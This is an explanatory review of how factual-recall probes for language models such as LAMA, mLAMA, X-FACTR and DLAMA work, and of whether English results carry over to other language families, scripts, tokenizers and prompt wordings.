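# Probing language models for facts in many languages: whether English results carry over to other language families and tokenizers

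## What a factual probe is and why it began in English

A factual probe tests which facts a language model can produce from its trained weights, without consulting a document. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The tester gives the model an unfinished sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of ____", and checks whether its most probable completion is correct. The percentage of correct completions over thousands of facts measures what researchers call factual recall.

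In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a collection of English test sentences that set the pattern for most later work. They asked whether a language model could replace a knowledge base, a database of facts that people or programs must fill in entry by entry. Other groups have since extended the test to dozens of languages, but much of what researchers believe about factual recall still comes from the English version and may not hold in other languages.

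### One fact, step by step

Most of the facts come from Wikidata, a free database maintained by volunteers. Wikidata stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Adolphe Adam, place of death, Paris). The tester writes one sentence template per relation, such as "[X] died in [Y]" for place of death. Replacing [X] with the subject and leaving [Y] blank gives a cloze prompt, such as "Adolphe Adam died in ____".

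Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. BERT, the Google model at the centre of the early probing work, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Common words such as "Paris" have their own token, but the tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces.

The tester puts a special mask token in the blank, and BERT computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the filler. Petroni and colleagues list the five most likely fillers that the larger version of BERT gave for this prompt, with the logarithm of each probability. Paris is first at −0.5, or about 61%. London is second at −3.5, or about 3%, and three more European capitals follow closely. The top prediction matches the object in the triple, so the fact scores 1.

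Other facts in the same list show how strict the scoring is. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ____", BERT gives Rome and Florence the same value to one decimal place, −1.8, but ranks Rome slightly higher. Conti was born in Florence, so the fact scores 0. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ____", BERT's top answer is "dogs". Wikidata lists "dog", so this fact also scores 0.

The usual summary figure is precision at one, or P@1, the share of facts for which the top prediction is correct. Testers compute it for each relation separately and then average over relations:

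P@1 of a relation = facts with a correct top prediction ÷ all facts in the relation

P@1 overall = sum of the relations' P@1 scores ÷ number of relations

This second step, macro-averaging, gives a relation with a few hundred facts the same weight as one with a thousand. In the largest part of LAMA, two of the 41 relations are one-to-one, like "capital of", and BERT-large averages 74.5% on them. They hold under 3% of the facts but get nearly 5% of the weight in the final average. For relations with many correct answers (a country has diplomatic relations with many others), Petroni and colleagues removed the other correct answers from the ranking before checking where the tested one ranked.

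### Masked models and generative models

BERT is a masked language model, trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and trained the model to restore them. They replaced 80% of the selected tokens with the mask token and 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged. A cloze prompt gives BERT the task it was trained on, so a tester can use the model without further training.

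Nearly all of today's large models generate text from left to right, one token at a time, and have no mask token to fill. The simplest way to adapt the probe is to end the prompt just before the object. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) uses the prompt "The main religion in Thailand is", with "Buddhism" as the expected next token. Another way is to let the model write freely. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows each of nine models three worked examples, allows up to ten tokens of output, and counts the output as correct if it begins with the expected answer.

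Both methods need the object at the end of the sentence or after it, which is unnatural in some languages. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, avoid this problem by having the model score complete sentences. For the triple (Albert Einstein, place of death, Princeton), they compute the probability of "Albert Einstein passed away in Princeton" and of four sentences with a wrong city in its place, adjust for length, average over five wordings, and take the most probable city as the model's answer. The object can then appear anywhere in the sentence. Because there are only five options, random guessing scores 20%, so scores from this test are not directly comparable with those from a test with thousands of possible answers.

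### LAMA and its limits

LAMA draws on four sources. BERT-large was the strongest of the six models that Petroni and colleagues tested on each of them.

| Source | What it holds | Facts | BERT-large, P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | places and dates of birth, places of death | 5,527 | 10.5% |
| T-REx | 41 Wikidata relations, at most 1,000 facts each | 34,039 | 32.3% |
| ConceptNet | common-sense relations, such as what birds have | 11,458 | 19.2% |
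| SQuAD | quiz-like questions rewritten as statements | 305 | 17.4% |

People usually quote BERT's T-REx score, which should be read alongside a baseline that uses no language model. The baseline ranks a relation's objects by how often they occur in the test data and reaches 22.0% on the same facts, so a procedure that ignores the subject can get about two-thirds of BERT's score. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned associations between names that often occur together without understanding the sentences. They also argued that the scores are a lower bound, since a different wording of the template sometimes brings out a fact that the chosen wording misses.

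Two of LAMA's design decisions matter a lot for other languages. First, it admits only objects that are a single token, so "France" can be an answer but "United States" cannot. Producing several tokens from a masked model involves extra settings that would affect the measurement. Second, it restricts every model to the roughly 21,000 tokens common to all the vocabularies, because a model with a larger vocabulary has more ways to go wrong (ELMo's had about 800,000 entries). These rules were a reasonable way to make six English models comparable, but they also limited the testable facts to those whose objects were on a list of English tokens.

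The rest of the design also relied on English. BERT was trained on 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books. Google-RE and T-REx link their facts to Wikipedia sentences that express them, the ConceptNet facts come from its English part, and Petroni and colleagues wrote the templates by hand in English. English also makes templates easy to reuse. A city's name keeps the same form after "in", and "was born" fits both men and women, so one template can work for a thousand subjects. In Russian, a city's name can change form after "in", and the verb for "was born" changes with the subject's gender.

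### Families, scripts and amounts of text

Two datasets extended LAMA beyond English at almost the same time. One of them, *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), has prompts in 23 languages from 11 families, in 10 scripts, with rules that adjust the grammar to each subject. It also includes objects of several tokens, which occur in more than three-quarters of the facts in the underlying database.

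*Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) introduced mLAMA, which covers 53 languages. The researchers translated the T-REx and Google-RE templates with Google Translate and looked up the names in existing databases. They tested multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedias in 104 languages, and had it choose only among candidates of the right type, such as cities.

A language family is a group of languages that descend from a common ancestor. The Indo-European languages descend from one spoken roughly six thousand years ago. They include English, Russian, Greek, Hindi, Persian and most other European languages, though not Finnish, Hungarian or Turkish. Languages in the same family can use different scripts. Hindi uses Devanagari, while Persian uses a script derived from that of Arabic, which belongs to a different family.

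A language's family also doesn't determine how much text exists for a model to learn from. Jiang and colleagues collected up to 1,000 facts for each of 46 relations and, for each language, kept those whose subject and object had names in that language. The number of facts kept is a rough measure of how well the written record covers the language.

| Language | Family | Script | Facts with names in the language |
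|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | Latin | 45,684 |
| Spanish | Indo-European | Latin | 37,065 |
| Russian | Indo-European | Cyrillic | 26,265 |
| Greek | Indo-European | Greek | 13,034 |
| Marathi | Indo-European | Devanagari | 7,877 |
| Punjabi | Indo-European | Gurmukhi | 5,455 |
| Japanese | Japonic | Japanese | 25,144 |
| Turkish | Turkic | Latin | 16,104 |
| Vietnamese | Austroasiatic | Latin | 13,642 |
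| Swahili | Niger-Congo | Latin | 6,834 |

Jiang and colleagues got their best scores in Indo-European languages, but those languages also had the most text and shared the Latin script, so we cannot tell from the scores alone whether language family, script or amount of text was responsible.

*Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) measured how consistently a model gives the same answers to the same questions in two languages. In BLOOM-3b, a multilingual generative model, answers in Vietnamese agreed well with those in English, French and Spanish, although Vietnamese is unrelated to them. Answers in Dutch did not, even though Dutch is closely related to English and uses the same script, because BLOOM's training text contained no Dutch. Across all the language pairs tested, agreement followed the number of shared tokens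 more closely than it followed how related the languages were. Asking whether a result holds outside Indo-European can therefore mix the effect of language family with the effects of shared tokens and training data.

### What it would mean for an English result to carry over

An English finding might carry over to another language in its scores, its ranking of models or methods, or its explanation, and these are separate claims. If every model scored half as well in Swahili as in English, the ranking would carry over but the scores would not. Two languages could also have the same score for different reasons. For example, the training data might have included the facts in one language, while in the other the model could guess them from people's names.

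Level is what most readers have in mind when they ask whether a model "knows as much" in Greek. It is the hardest of the three to establish because the tests differ between languages. Not all of mLAMA's facts exist in all 53 languages, so Kassner and colleagues declined to compare absolute scores. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025), which tested the generative model Llama 2 on mLAMA's facts, avoided the comparison for the same reason. Newer datasets remove at least this obstacle. *PolyFact* (2026), for example, tests identical facts in twelve languages. However, *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) put the same questions to 30 models in six languages and still found uneven accuracy, even in languages that were part of a model's training.

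For anyone choosing a model, how the models rank matters more than their scores. In English, BERT-large beat its rivals. Jiang and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with models built for a single language, and the multilingual model did better in Dutch, Spanish and Greek but worse in English, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Someone who had run the comparison only in English would have picked the worse model for Greek. The results don't divide by language family, since the multilingual model did worse in both Russian and Chinese. Jiang and colleagues suspected that the differences came from the text each single-language model was trained on.

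An explanation is a claim about why a model recalls some facts and misses others. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better on facts whose object occurs often in its training text, but the subject's frequency made no such difference. To check this in Persian, researchers would have to decide which languages' text to count, since a multilingual model may have learned a fact in English and be producing it in Persian.

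Oji and colleagues addressed this problem by taking a model trained on English, continuing its training on Persian text from which they had deleted every sentence naming the subjects of their test facts, and then probing it in Persian. Few facts transferred, and those that did mostly had subjects that are common in the English text. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, accuracy in Persian was close to that of a model with no Persian training. The model was small, at 572 million parameters, and the experiment covers only one pair of languages. It also measures transfer between languages, whereas Petroni and colleagues measured recall within one. Still, the results suggest that the frequency of a name in English text affects accuracy in Persian, and a study confined to English could not have separated this effect from that of ordinary exposure to the fact.

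## Choosing facts that can be asked in every language

To use a factual probe in another language, researchers must translate its templates and names. There are only a few dozen templates, one for each relation, but tens of thousands of names. Researchers therefore look the names up in Wikidata, where volunteers record what each person, place or company is called in each language. The facts available in a language depend on which names have been entered, so a tester cannot ask about a Belgian painter in Tamil if nobody has recorded the painter's Tamil name.

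### What the lookup loses

Kassner and colleagues began mLAMA with LAMA's 39,567 triples from T-REx and Google-RE. They looked up the names in each language in Wikidata and in Google's Knowledge Graph, a similar database. Even English kept only 37,498 triples, because some names were missing. On average across languages, 34% of the triples remained. They then dropped every language with less than 20% coverage, which left 53 languages with an average of 43%. Results on mLAMA therefore cover only about half of multilingual BERT's languages, mostly the better documented ones.

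Jiang and colleagues sampled facts for X-FACTR in proportion to how often T-REx links each fact to a sentence in the opening summary of a Wikipedia article, so the sample resembles the facts people write about. They did not require names in every language, because that would have biased the sample. As a result, coverage is very unequal, from 45,684 facts in English to 4,053 in Ilokano, a language of the northern Philippines.

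Both datasets therefore test each language on different facts. Volunteers are more likely to have entered a Yoruba name for Barack Obama than for a minor French composer, so the facts that can be translated are likely to be the better known ones.

Suppose a model gets 60% of famous facts and 10% of obscure facts right in every language. If half of the facts tested in English are famous, its English score is 35%. If nine-tenths of the facts tested in Swahili are famous, its Swahili score is 55%, although it is equally accurate on each kind of fact in both languages. Models usually score lower in poorly documented languages than in English, so testing more famous facts in those languages would hide part of the gap. To address this, Kassner and colleagues used relative precision, which divides a language's score by the English score on the same facts.

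However, a recorded name does not always mean that its subject is famous. X-FACTR has 8,160 facts in Cebuano, another Philippine language, and only 6,834 in Swahili. But Kassner and colleagues note that the Cebuano Wikipedia consists mostly of machine-translated articles, so some Cebuano names may reflect what a program processed rather than what Cebuano speakers write about.

### One small set or many large ones

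The obvious way to make languages comparable is to keep only the facts available in all of them. Qi and colleagues did this when they filtered X-FACTR and mLAMA to make BMLAMA, requiring every question and all its candidate answers to exist in every language. This left 6,792 facts across 41 relations for 17 languages, but only 3,070 facts across 30 relations for 53 languages.

With a shared set of facts, as in BMLAMA, every pair of languages is tested on the same questions, so overlap figures can be compared across pairs. Jiang and colleagues had earlier measured how much correct answers overlap between languages, but they filtered the facts separately for each pair. They compared English and Dutch on one set of facts and English and Marathi on another, so the two overlap figures were not strictly comparable.

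Using only facts available in every language introduces a bias, because the worst-documented languages limit which facts can be included. Qi and colleagues warn that such a set will lean towards the regions that databases like Wikidata cover best, and they acknowledge that the facts in their benchmark, BMLAMA, are probably more relevant to the Western world. Each BMLAMA question has only about ten candidate answers, so random guessing scores roughly 10%.

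Large, unequal sets keep more facts for each language, including obscure ones, and work well for comparisons within one language, such as between two models in Greek. Semenov and Sennrich used mLAMA this way to compare different wordings of the same facts, and note that balanced sets become much harder to build beyond three or four languages.

The small shared set is better for comparing languages, despite its bias. Some evidence suggests that shrinking the set does limited damage. Qi and colleagues tested XLM-R, another multilingual masked model, on the 17-language set and got results consistent with those on X-FACTR.

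### Facts that a model can guess

A fact that can be asked in every language may still reveal little about a model's knowledge. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, tested BERT on the native languages of several French actors. It correctly predicted French for Jean Marais, but wrongly predicted Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis and Kurdish for Kad Merad. All four predictions fit the sound of the actor's name.

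To see how much such guessing contributed to BERT's score, Poerner and colleagues built LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), a subset of LAMA without the easiest questions. They first deleted every fact whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 81% of the facts about manufacturers and 75% of those about what a thing is named after.

They then used BERT to find personal names that gave away the answer. For Jean Marais, they had it complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ____" and the same sentence with "Marais". If French was among the top three answers for either name, they deleted the fact about his language. They did the same with cities and countries for facts about places of birth and death and about nationality.

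When Kassner and colleagues let BERT choose only among answers of the right type, its P@1 was 38.5% on LAMA and 29.0% on LAMA-UHN. Multilingual BERT, asked in English, fell from 35.0% to 25.7%. These drops of about nine points don't measure guessing exactly, because a model that could guess who makes the Fiat Multipla may also know it.

A second experiment by Poerner and colleagues supports their reading, though. They built a variant of BERT that replaced the pieces of a name with a single vector, learned from Wikipedia, for the person or thing. This variant had less spelling to guess from, and its accuracy fell less than BERT's when they removed the easy questions.

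LAMA-UHN is a subset for English, and its filters do not carry over automatically to other languages. A search for the whole answer inside the subject catches "Christmas Island is named after Christmas" in English. It misses the German version, because the island is *Weihnachtsinsel* and the holiday is *Weihnachten*. Conversely, the English word "ladybird" gives no hint that the animal is a beetle, but the German *Marienkäfer* ends in *Käfer*, "beetle". Anyone who wants a hard-to-guess subset in German has to filter the German names.

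The problem is worse for claims about knowledge shared between languages. Jiang and colleagues took every fact that multilingual BERT recalled in at least one language and counted the languages in which it recalled each one. It recalled only 3% of these facts in more than five languages. In most of those, the answer was part of the subject's name, so the model could have answered correctly with little knowledge.

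Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, found the same pattern with a different method. For each of mLAMA's 53 languages, they searched the Wikipedia text used to train multilingual BERT for passages containing both the subject and the object of a fact. If the model was right but no such passage existed, it might have learned the fact from another language or guessed.

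Many of these answers could be guessed. In some, the subject and object shared tokens, as in "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega". In others, the name hinted at the answer, as in "The native language of Go Hyeon-jeong is Korean". Others, such as the network that first aired *Crime & Punishment*, had no such clues, and some of these remained in Albanian, Slovenian and Galician. The search looked for exact names, so it would have missed passages that referred to the same people or things differently. Even the remaining cases are therefore only probable transfers.

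A model can also guess an answer without using the subject of the question. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues) attributes the good scores of masked models mainly to prompts that steer them towards answers that are common in the dataset. Keleg and Magdy (2023) found in *DLAMA* that French is the right answer to 60% of mLAMA's questions about native languages.

They also looked at the religion questions, where Islam is the answer to 53.7% of the English triples. Multilingual BERT scored 54.6% in Russian and 23.1% in Arabic, but they could not tell whether it knew the answers or had a default answer that happened to match. When one answer is this common, a model can score well in a language just by defaulting to it. The model's usual answer was Buddhism in Thai and Korean, Hinduism in Tamil and Christianity in Armenian.

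### The Western tilt, and two attempts to correct it

Keleg and Magdy measured how much the older datasets favour Western facts. For 26 relations that involve people or places, they counted the triples whose subject or object belonged to one of 21 Western countries. The share was 63.6% in LAMA, 62.7% in X-FACTR and 57.1% in T-REx, the source of the other two. Keleg and Magdy attribute the bias to T-REx's rule that a fact must match a summary in the English Wikipedia. LAMA's restriction to single-token answers may have increased the bias.

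The DLAMA dataset draws its facts directly from Wikidata. The procedure selects people by citizenship and places by location, so a query can return facts about, for example, the Arab League countries. It ranks the results by the length of the subject's longest Wikipedia article, assuming that editors check long articles more carefully. It then collects every correct answer to each question and discards any triple missing a name in any of the chosen languages. It also accepts a broader answer where Wikidata has a narrow one, such as English for American English.

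The first version has 78,259 triples over 20 relations, split into three sets. Each set pairs Western facts with facts from another region, with up to 1,000 facts per relation from each side. Keleg and Magdy tested multilingual BERT and four monolingual models: arBERT for Arabic, KyKim for Korean, BETO for Spanish and the original BERT for English.

| Region paired with the West | Prompt language | Model | P@1, regional facts | P@1, Western facts |
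|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab countries | Arabic | Multilingual BERT | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| Arab countries | Arabic | arBERT | 33.6% | 23.0% |
| Arab countries | English | Multilingual BERT | 21.2% | 37.7% |
| Arab countries | English | BERT | 27.5% | 31.3% |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean | Multilingual BERT | 16.4% | 28.5% |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean | KyKim | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| East and Southeast Asia | English | Multilingual BERT | 33.0% | 39.9% |
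| East and Southeast Asia | English | BERT | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| South America | Spanish | Multilingual BERT | 25.4% | 33.8% |
| South America | Spanish | BETO | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| South America | English | Multilingual BERT | 27.0% | 37.6% |
| South America | English | BERT | 26.9% | 31.3% |

Multilingual BERT did better on Western facts whatever the language of the prompt. The Arabic and Korean models did better on facts from their own regions, but English BERT did better on Asian facts than on Western ones, and the Spanish model did worse on South American facts. Spain counts as Western here, so Spanish is spoken in both the Western and South American groups.

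The choice of facts can considerably change the gap between languages. On mLAMA, English BERT scored 37.9% and arBERT 24.4%, a difference of 13.5 points. On DLAMA they scored 29.6% and 27.7%, a difference of about 2 points. For Korean, the gap shrank from about 26 points to 14. But multilingual BERT's lead in English over Arabic narrowed only from about 19 points to 16, so the choice of facts does not explain most of that gap. The two datasets also accept different answers, so the origin of the facts may not account for all of the change.

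DLAMA does not remove guessing either. When asked for the original language of a film or other work, arBERT answered Arabic for 30.8% of the Western items, and English BERT answered English for 44.6% of the Arab ones. Such default answers raise a model's score on its own region even when it knows nothing about the particular works. Because each set includes a contrasting region, a tester can at least detect these defaults.

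The dataset also depends on what Wikidata contains. The same query for sister cities returned 468 Western facts and only 67 Arab ones, and requiring names in both languages may have excluded facts that matter only locally.

In *GeoMLAMA*, Yin, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked about customs to avoid the lookup of names. For example, a wedding dress is usually white in the United States but red in traditional Chinese weddings. Annotators from the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya listed ideas that exist everywhere but differ between countries, avoiding terms specific to one region, such as the names of festivals. They wrote prompts in English, supplied the right answers for each country and checked them with a small survey.

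Google Translate then produced versions in Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili, and people familiar with the languages corrected them. The result is 3,125 prompts, 625 in each language, covering 16 concepts.

The model chooses from a list that includes the right answers for all five countries and some wrong ones. Yin and colleagues score each candidate with and without the country in the prompt and subtract the second score from the first, so that "knives" doesn't score higher than "chopsticks" just because it is a more common word.

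Eleven multilingual models mostly scored between 30% and 40%, which is 2 to 15% better than random guessing. When Yin and colleagues left out the country, most models' answers fitted India best and the United States poorly, so the models showed no built-in preference for American customs on these questions.

A country's own language was usually not the best one to ask in. English worked best for questions about China and India, and Persian worked best for the United States in all eleven models. Iran was the only country whose own language worked best. Yin and colleagues suggest that people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows, so a country's customs may appear more often in foreign text.

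Their evidence for this is thin. "Rice", "staple food" and "China" occur together 25 times in the English Wikipedia and only 3 times, in translation, in the Chinese one. But the Chinese Wikipedia has only between a seventh and an eighth as many sentences, so the rate is about the same in both. The explanation also does not account for why Persian, one of the weakest languages overall, was the best one for asking about American habits. With only 16 concepts, a few translated prompts or candidate lists that happen to favour American answers could produce the same result.

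## Wording the prompts and listing the accepted answers

Once a tester has the names for a fact in the target language, they have to fit them into a sentence. Unlike in English, the rest of the sentence often has to change depending on the names.

If a tester translates a template once and reuses it for a thousand people, many of the sentences will be ungrammatical, and the word that belongs in the blank may not be the form that Wikidata lists. French has several words for "in" before a country, and Kassner and colleagues give the examples "à Chypre", "au Mexique" and "en Inde". In Czech, the verb agrees with the person's gender, so Karel Schwarzenberg "se narodil v Praze" (was born in Prague), but the actress Marion Davies "se narodila v Brooklynu". The city's name can also change after "in", as when *Praha* (Prague) becomes *Praze*.

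### Templates with grammar built in

For X-FACTR, Jiang and colleagues wrote templates that contain grammatical instructions. In simplified notation, the Russian one for "[X] was born in [Y]" is:

[X, nominative] родился (if X is masculine) | родилась (feminine) | родилось (neuter) в [Y, essive]

The nominative is the dictionary form of a name, and "essive" is X-FACTR's label for the case that follows "in". To fill the template for the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya, a program reads her gender from Wikidata and selects *родилась*. For subjects that are not people, the program uses rules that native speakers helped write, such as guessing the gender from the word's ending or category (city, country, organisation). A second program, trained on tables of word forms, then produces the right case. Moscow is *Москва* in the dictionary but *Москве* in this sentence, and the model must produce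 *Москве* to be marked correct.

Jiang and colleagues showed native speakers of five languages ten completed sentences per template. The speakers accepted 97.9% of the Spanish sentences and 90.5% of the Yoruba ones, but only 81.9% of the Russian, 82.3% of the Marathi and 86.7% of the Greek sentences. Most of the faulty sentences in Marathi and Russian had inflection errors, although Jiang and colleagues attribute most errors to awkward wording or to relations with several senses. In Marathi, 17.7% of the sentences had an error and 15.1% had an inflection error. In Russian, 18.1% had an error and 16.1% had an inflection error, counting mistakes of gender and number. The program that inflected the words often guessed the wrong gender for entities in Russian, and it had little Marathi text to learn from.

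Some errors come from the English templates, so correct inflection does not fix them. LAMA uses the template "[X] is a legal term in [Y]" for the relation between an institution or law and its jurisdiction. X-FACTR therefore contains the prompt "KGB is a legal term in ____", with "the Soviet Union" as the correct answer.

### Does better wording raise the score?

Kassner and colleagues used a less laborious method for mLAMA, with one machine-translated template per relation, and checked how this affected their results. Native speakers corrected the German, Hindi and Japanese templates, then reworded some so that multilingual BERT would fill the blank with the right kind of answer. In this test the model could answer with anything in its vocabulary.

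| Language | Machine translation, P@1 | After corrections | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 18.1% | 19.4% (6 templates changed) | 20.9% (18 changed) |
| Hindi | 5.4% | 6.2% (14 changed) | 6.2% (1 changed) |
| Japanese | 0.4% | 0.4% (14 changed) | 0.7% (5 changed) |

They concluded that corrections have little effect. They also compared their machine-translated templates with X-FACTR's hand-written ones in 14 languages, this time with typed querying, in which the model chooses only among candidates of the right kind. The machine-translated templates averaged 0.24 and the hand-written ones 0.23.

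The German result is less negative than it looks because P@1 is averaged over relations, of which mLAMA has 44. If the test covered all of them, a 1.3-point rise from correcting six templates means that each correction added about nine points to its own relation on average. The Japanese score is too close to zero to show much. The native speakers repaired the templates' fixed words, but a single template still could not change to fit each name.

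Schott, Furman and Bhat (2023), in *Polyglot or Not?*, still cited the finding to support using Google Translate to translate their English statements into 19 languages. They tested both masked models and left-to-right models such as LLaMA, whereas Kassner and colleagues had tested only masked models.

Semenov and Sennrich doubted that the finding would hold for left-to-right models. They tested Llama-2-7B on the same facts in up to three wordings. The first was mLAMA's template with the Wikidata names inserted. The second was a Google Translate translation of the complete English sentence. The third was a GPT-4o-mini translation of that sentence, prompted with 20 worked examples. GPT-4o-mini had to use the Wikidata names but could inflect them.

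Semenov and Sennrich cut each sentence off just before the object and had the model rank the correct object against up to 50 wrong ones of the same type. Their measure, R@1, is the share of facts whose correct object ranks first. The four Slavic languages (the first four rows below) cover 15 relations, and the other languages cover eight.

| Language | Template | Google Translate, whole sentence | GPT-4o-mini, whole sentence |
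|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.512 | 0.586 | 0.545 |
| Czech | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Ukrainian | 0.488 | 0.525 | 0.492 |
| Croatian | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.653 |
| Spanish | 0.725 | 0.725 | – |
| Danish | 0.568 | 0.640 | – |
| Vietnamese | 0.587 | 0.765 | – |
| Indonesian | 0.547 | 0.786 | – |
| Chinese | 0.020 | 0.059 | – |

Google's translated sentences raised the score in seven of the nine languages, but grammar explains only part of this. Vietnamese and Indonesian have little inflection, yet they gained the most. Semenov and Sennrich attribute those gains mainly to better translations of the relation.

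mLAMA's Czech template for "The capital of [X] is [Y]" uses *kapitál*, which means capital in the sense of money, instead of *hlavní město*, "capital city". With the right word, R@1 for this relation rose from 0.52 to 0.89. The relation supplies 453 of about 3,900 Czech facts and accounts for between a quarter and a half of the total Czech gain, depending on whether the average weights relations or facts equally.

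The reverse question, which gives the capital and asks for the country, rose only from 0.79 to 0.83. A mistranslation was therefore the main reason Llama 2 seemed much better at naming the country than the capital under the faulty templates. The asymmetry resembles the reversal curse, seen in English, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to produce "B is A".

Google Translate also sometimes added what kind of thing the subject is, which helps when a film title such as "The Pianist" could also be an ordinary phrase. In Chinese, it often kept a name in Latin letters or gave both spellings, which accounts for most of the small gain there.

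GPT-4o-mini had less freedom to add such clarifications, so its sentences are better evidence of the effect of correct wording alone. In Russian sentences about women's births and deaths, it used the feminine verb ending 93% of the time, compared with 81% for Google and 0% for the templates. But across all relations, R@1 with its sentences was only three or four points higher than with the templates in Russian and Czech, about the same in Ukrainian, and five points lower in Croatian.

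The results for sentences about women are also mixed. Google's wording raised R@1 from 0.375 to 0.591 in Czech but lowered it from 0.311 to 0.246 in Ukrainian, even though 90% of the Ukrainian verbs were now right. These groups are small. The Ukrainian scores are consistent with a group of 61 facts, in which case the drop would be four facts.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kassner and colleagues showed that, averaged over 14 languages, grammatically correct templates did not help multilingual BERT choose among candidates. Such an average can hide gains in some languages and losses in others. Semenov and Sennrich showed that mLAMA's templates understate what one left-to-right model can recall in most of the nine languages they tested. The reasons include mistranslation and missing context as well as grammar.

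Model type may also matter, since a masked model can use the words after the blank. Neither team tested this by running both kinds of model on the same sentences.

For comparisons between languages, the unevenness of the gains is a bigger problem than their average size. On the same facts, Llama 2 scores 18 points higher in Spanish than in Indonesian with templates, but six points lower with Google's sentences. Semenov and Sennrich do not compare languages, but the reversal shows that wording alone can change which language scores higher.

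Checking thousands of sentences by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for automatic checks. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) ran English templates through five translation systems and kept translations that two systems agreed on or that came from Microsoft's translator, which native speakers had found reliable in several languages. Fourteen native speakers then reviewed samples in 11 of the languages. Agreement between systems does little to prevent errors like *kapitál*, since several systems can mistranslate an ambiguous English word in the same way.

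Semenov and Sennrich tried grammar checkers, which mostly caught spelling mistakes, and sentence probability, which did not reliably identify the fluent version. COMET, a program that estimates translation quality, worked better. In Russian, Ukrainian and Danish, the relations whose COMET scores improved most also tended to gain most in R@1.

### When the verb comes after the blank

Turkish, Japanese and Hindi normally put the verb last. In Turkish, "Einstein was born in Ulm" is *Einstein Ulm'da doğdu*, literally "Einstein in-Ulm was-born", and "Einstein died in Princeton" is *Einstein Princeton'da öldü*. When the place is left blank, a masked model can use the verb that follows it. A left-to-right model has to predict the place before the verb appears, so its prompt for both facts is "Einstein", which doesn't show whether the tester wants the place of birth or of death.

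In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) avoided this by giving left-to-right models only templates that end with the object. This left over 4,000 facts each in English, Spanish, Russian and Arabic, but only 2,278 in Turkish, 1,790 in Japanese and 1,444 in Korean, another verb-final language. To get even that many, they had to drop the rule that each fact must exist in every language.

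They tested the left-to-right model XGLM on these templates. They could use all the templates with mT5 because it reads the whole sentence, including the gap, before it writes the missing words.

| Language | XGLM, object-final templates only | mT5, all templates |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.7% | 40.0% |
| Turkish | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| Korean | 8.0% | 16.7% |
| Japanese | 0.3% | 8.7% |

XGLM does better in English and worse in all three verb-final languages. The models also differ in their training, so word order may not be the only cause. Fierro and colleagues also counted a fact as correct if any available template elicited it, so fewer templates gave a model fewer chances to get the fact right.

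Because they had so few correct answers to study, they left Japanese and Persian out of their analysis of how left-to-right models retrieve facts internally, and also left out Korean for XGLM. Their conclusions about these models therefore rest mostly on languages in which the verb comes before the object.

The dataset by Schott and colleagues also requires the object to come at the end of the sentence, and an average fact appears in only 12 of its 20 languages. They chose the languages LLaMA was trained on, all Indo-European except Hungarian, and left Hindi and Japanese for later work with native speakers.

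Prompts can be worded as questions so that the relation always comes before the answer. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) does this in its KLAR dataset, with prompts such as "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". Because the answer stands outside the sentence, it can usually keep its dictionary form in a language like Russian. KLAR has 2,619 facts in 17 languages, all taken from BMLAMA, and leaves out relations with several correct answers.

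Another solution is to score complete sentences, as Oji and colleagues did in Persian. Qi and colleagues do the same with BMLAMA's candidates. For a sentence of *l* tokens containing candidate *c*:

score(*c*) = (1/*l*) × the sum, over all *l* tokens, of log P(token | the tokens before it)

The verb now affects the result. A model that has learned where Einstein died should give *öldü* (died) a higher probability than *doğdu* (was born) after *Einstein Princeton'da*, which raises the score of Princeton in the sentence about Einstein's death. But the method needs a list of candidates, so it cannot test what a model would write without one.

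Models have done far better in verb-final languages on KLAR than on BMLAMA. On KLAR, Llama-2-7B answered 63.1% of questions correctly in Japanese, 62.1% in Korean and 81.4% in English. On BMLAMA, with whole-sentence scoring, the older LLaMA-7b got 19.9% in Japanese, 19.0% in Korean and 51.7% in English, where random guessing gives about 10%. The Japanese score is 78% of the English one on KLAR and 38% on BMLAMA. The question format probably contributes to this difference, but the model and the selection of relations also changed.

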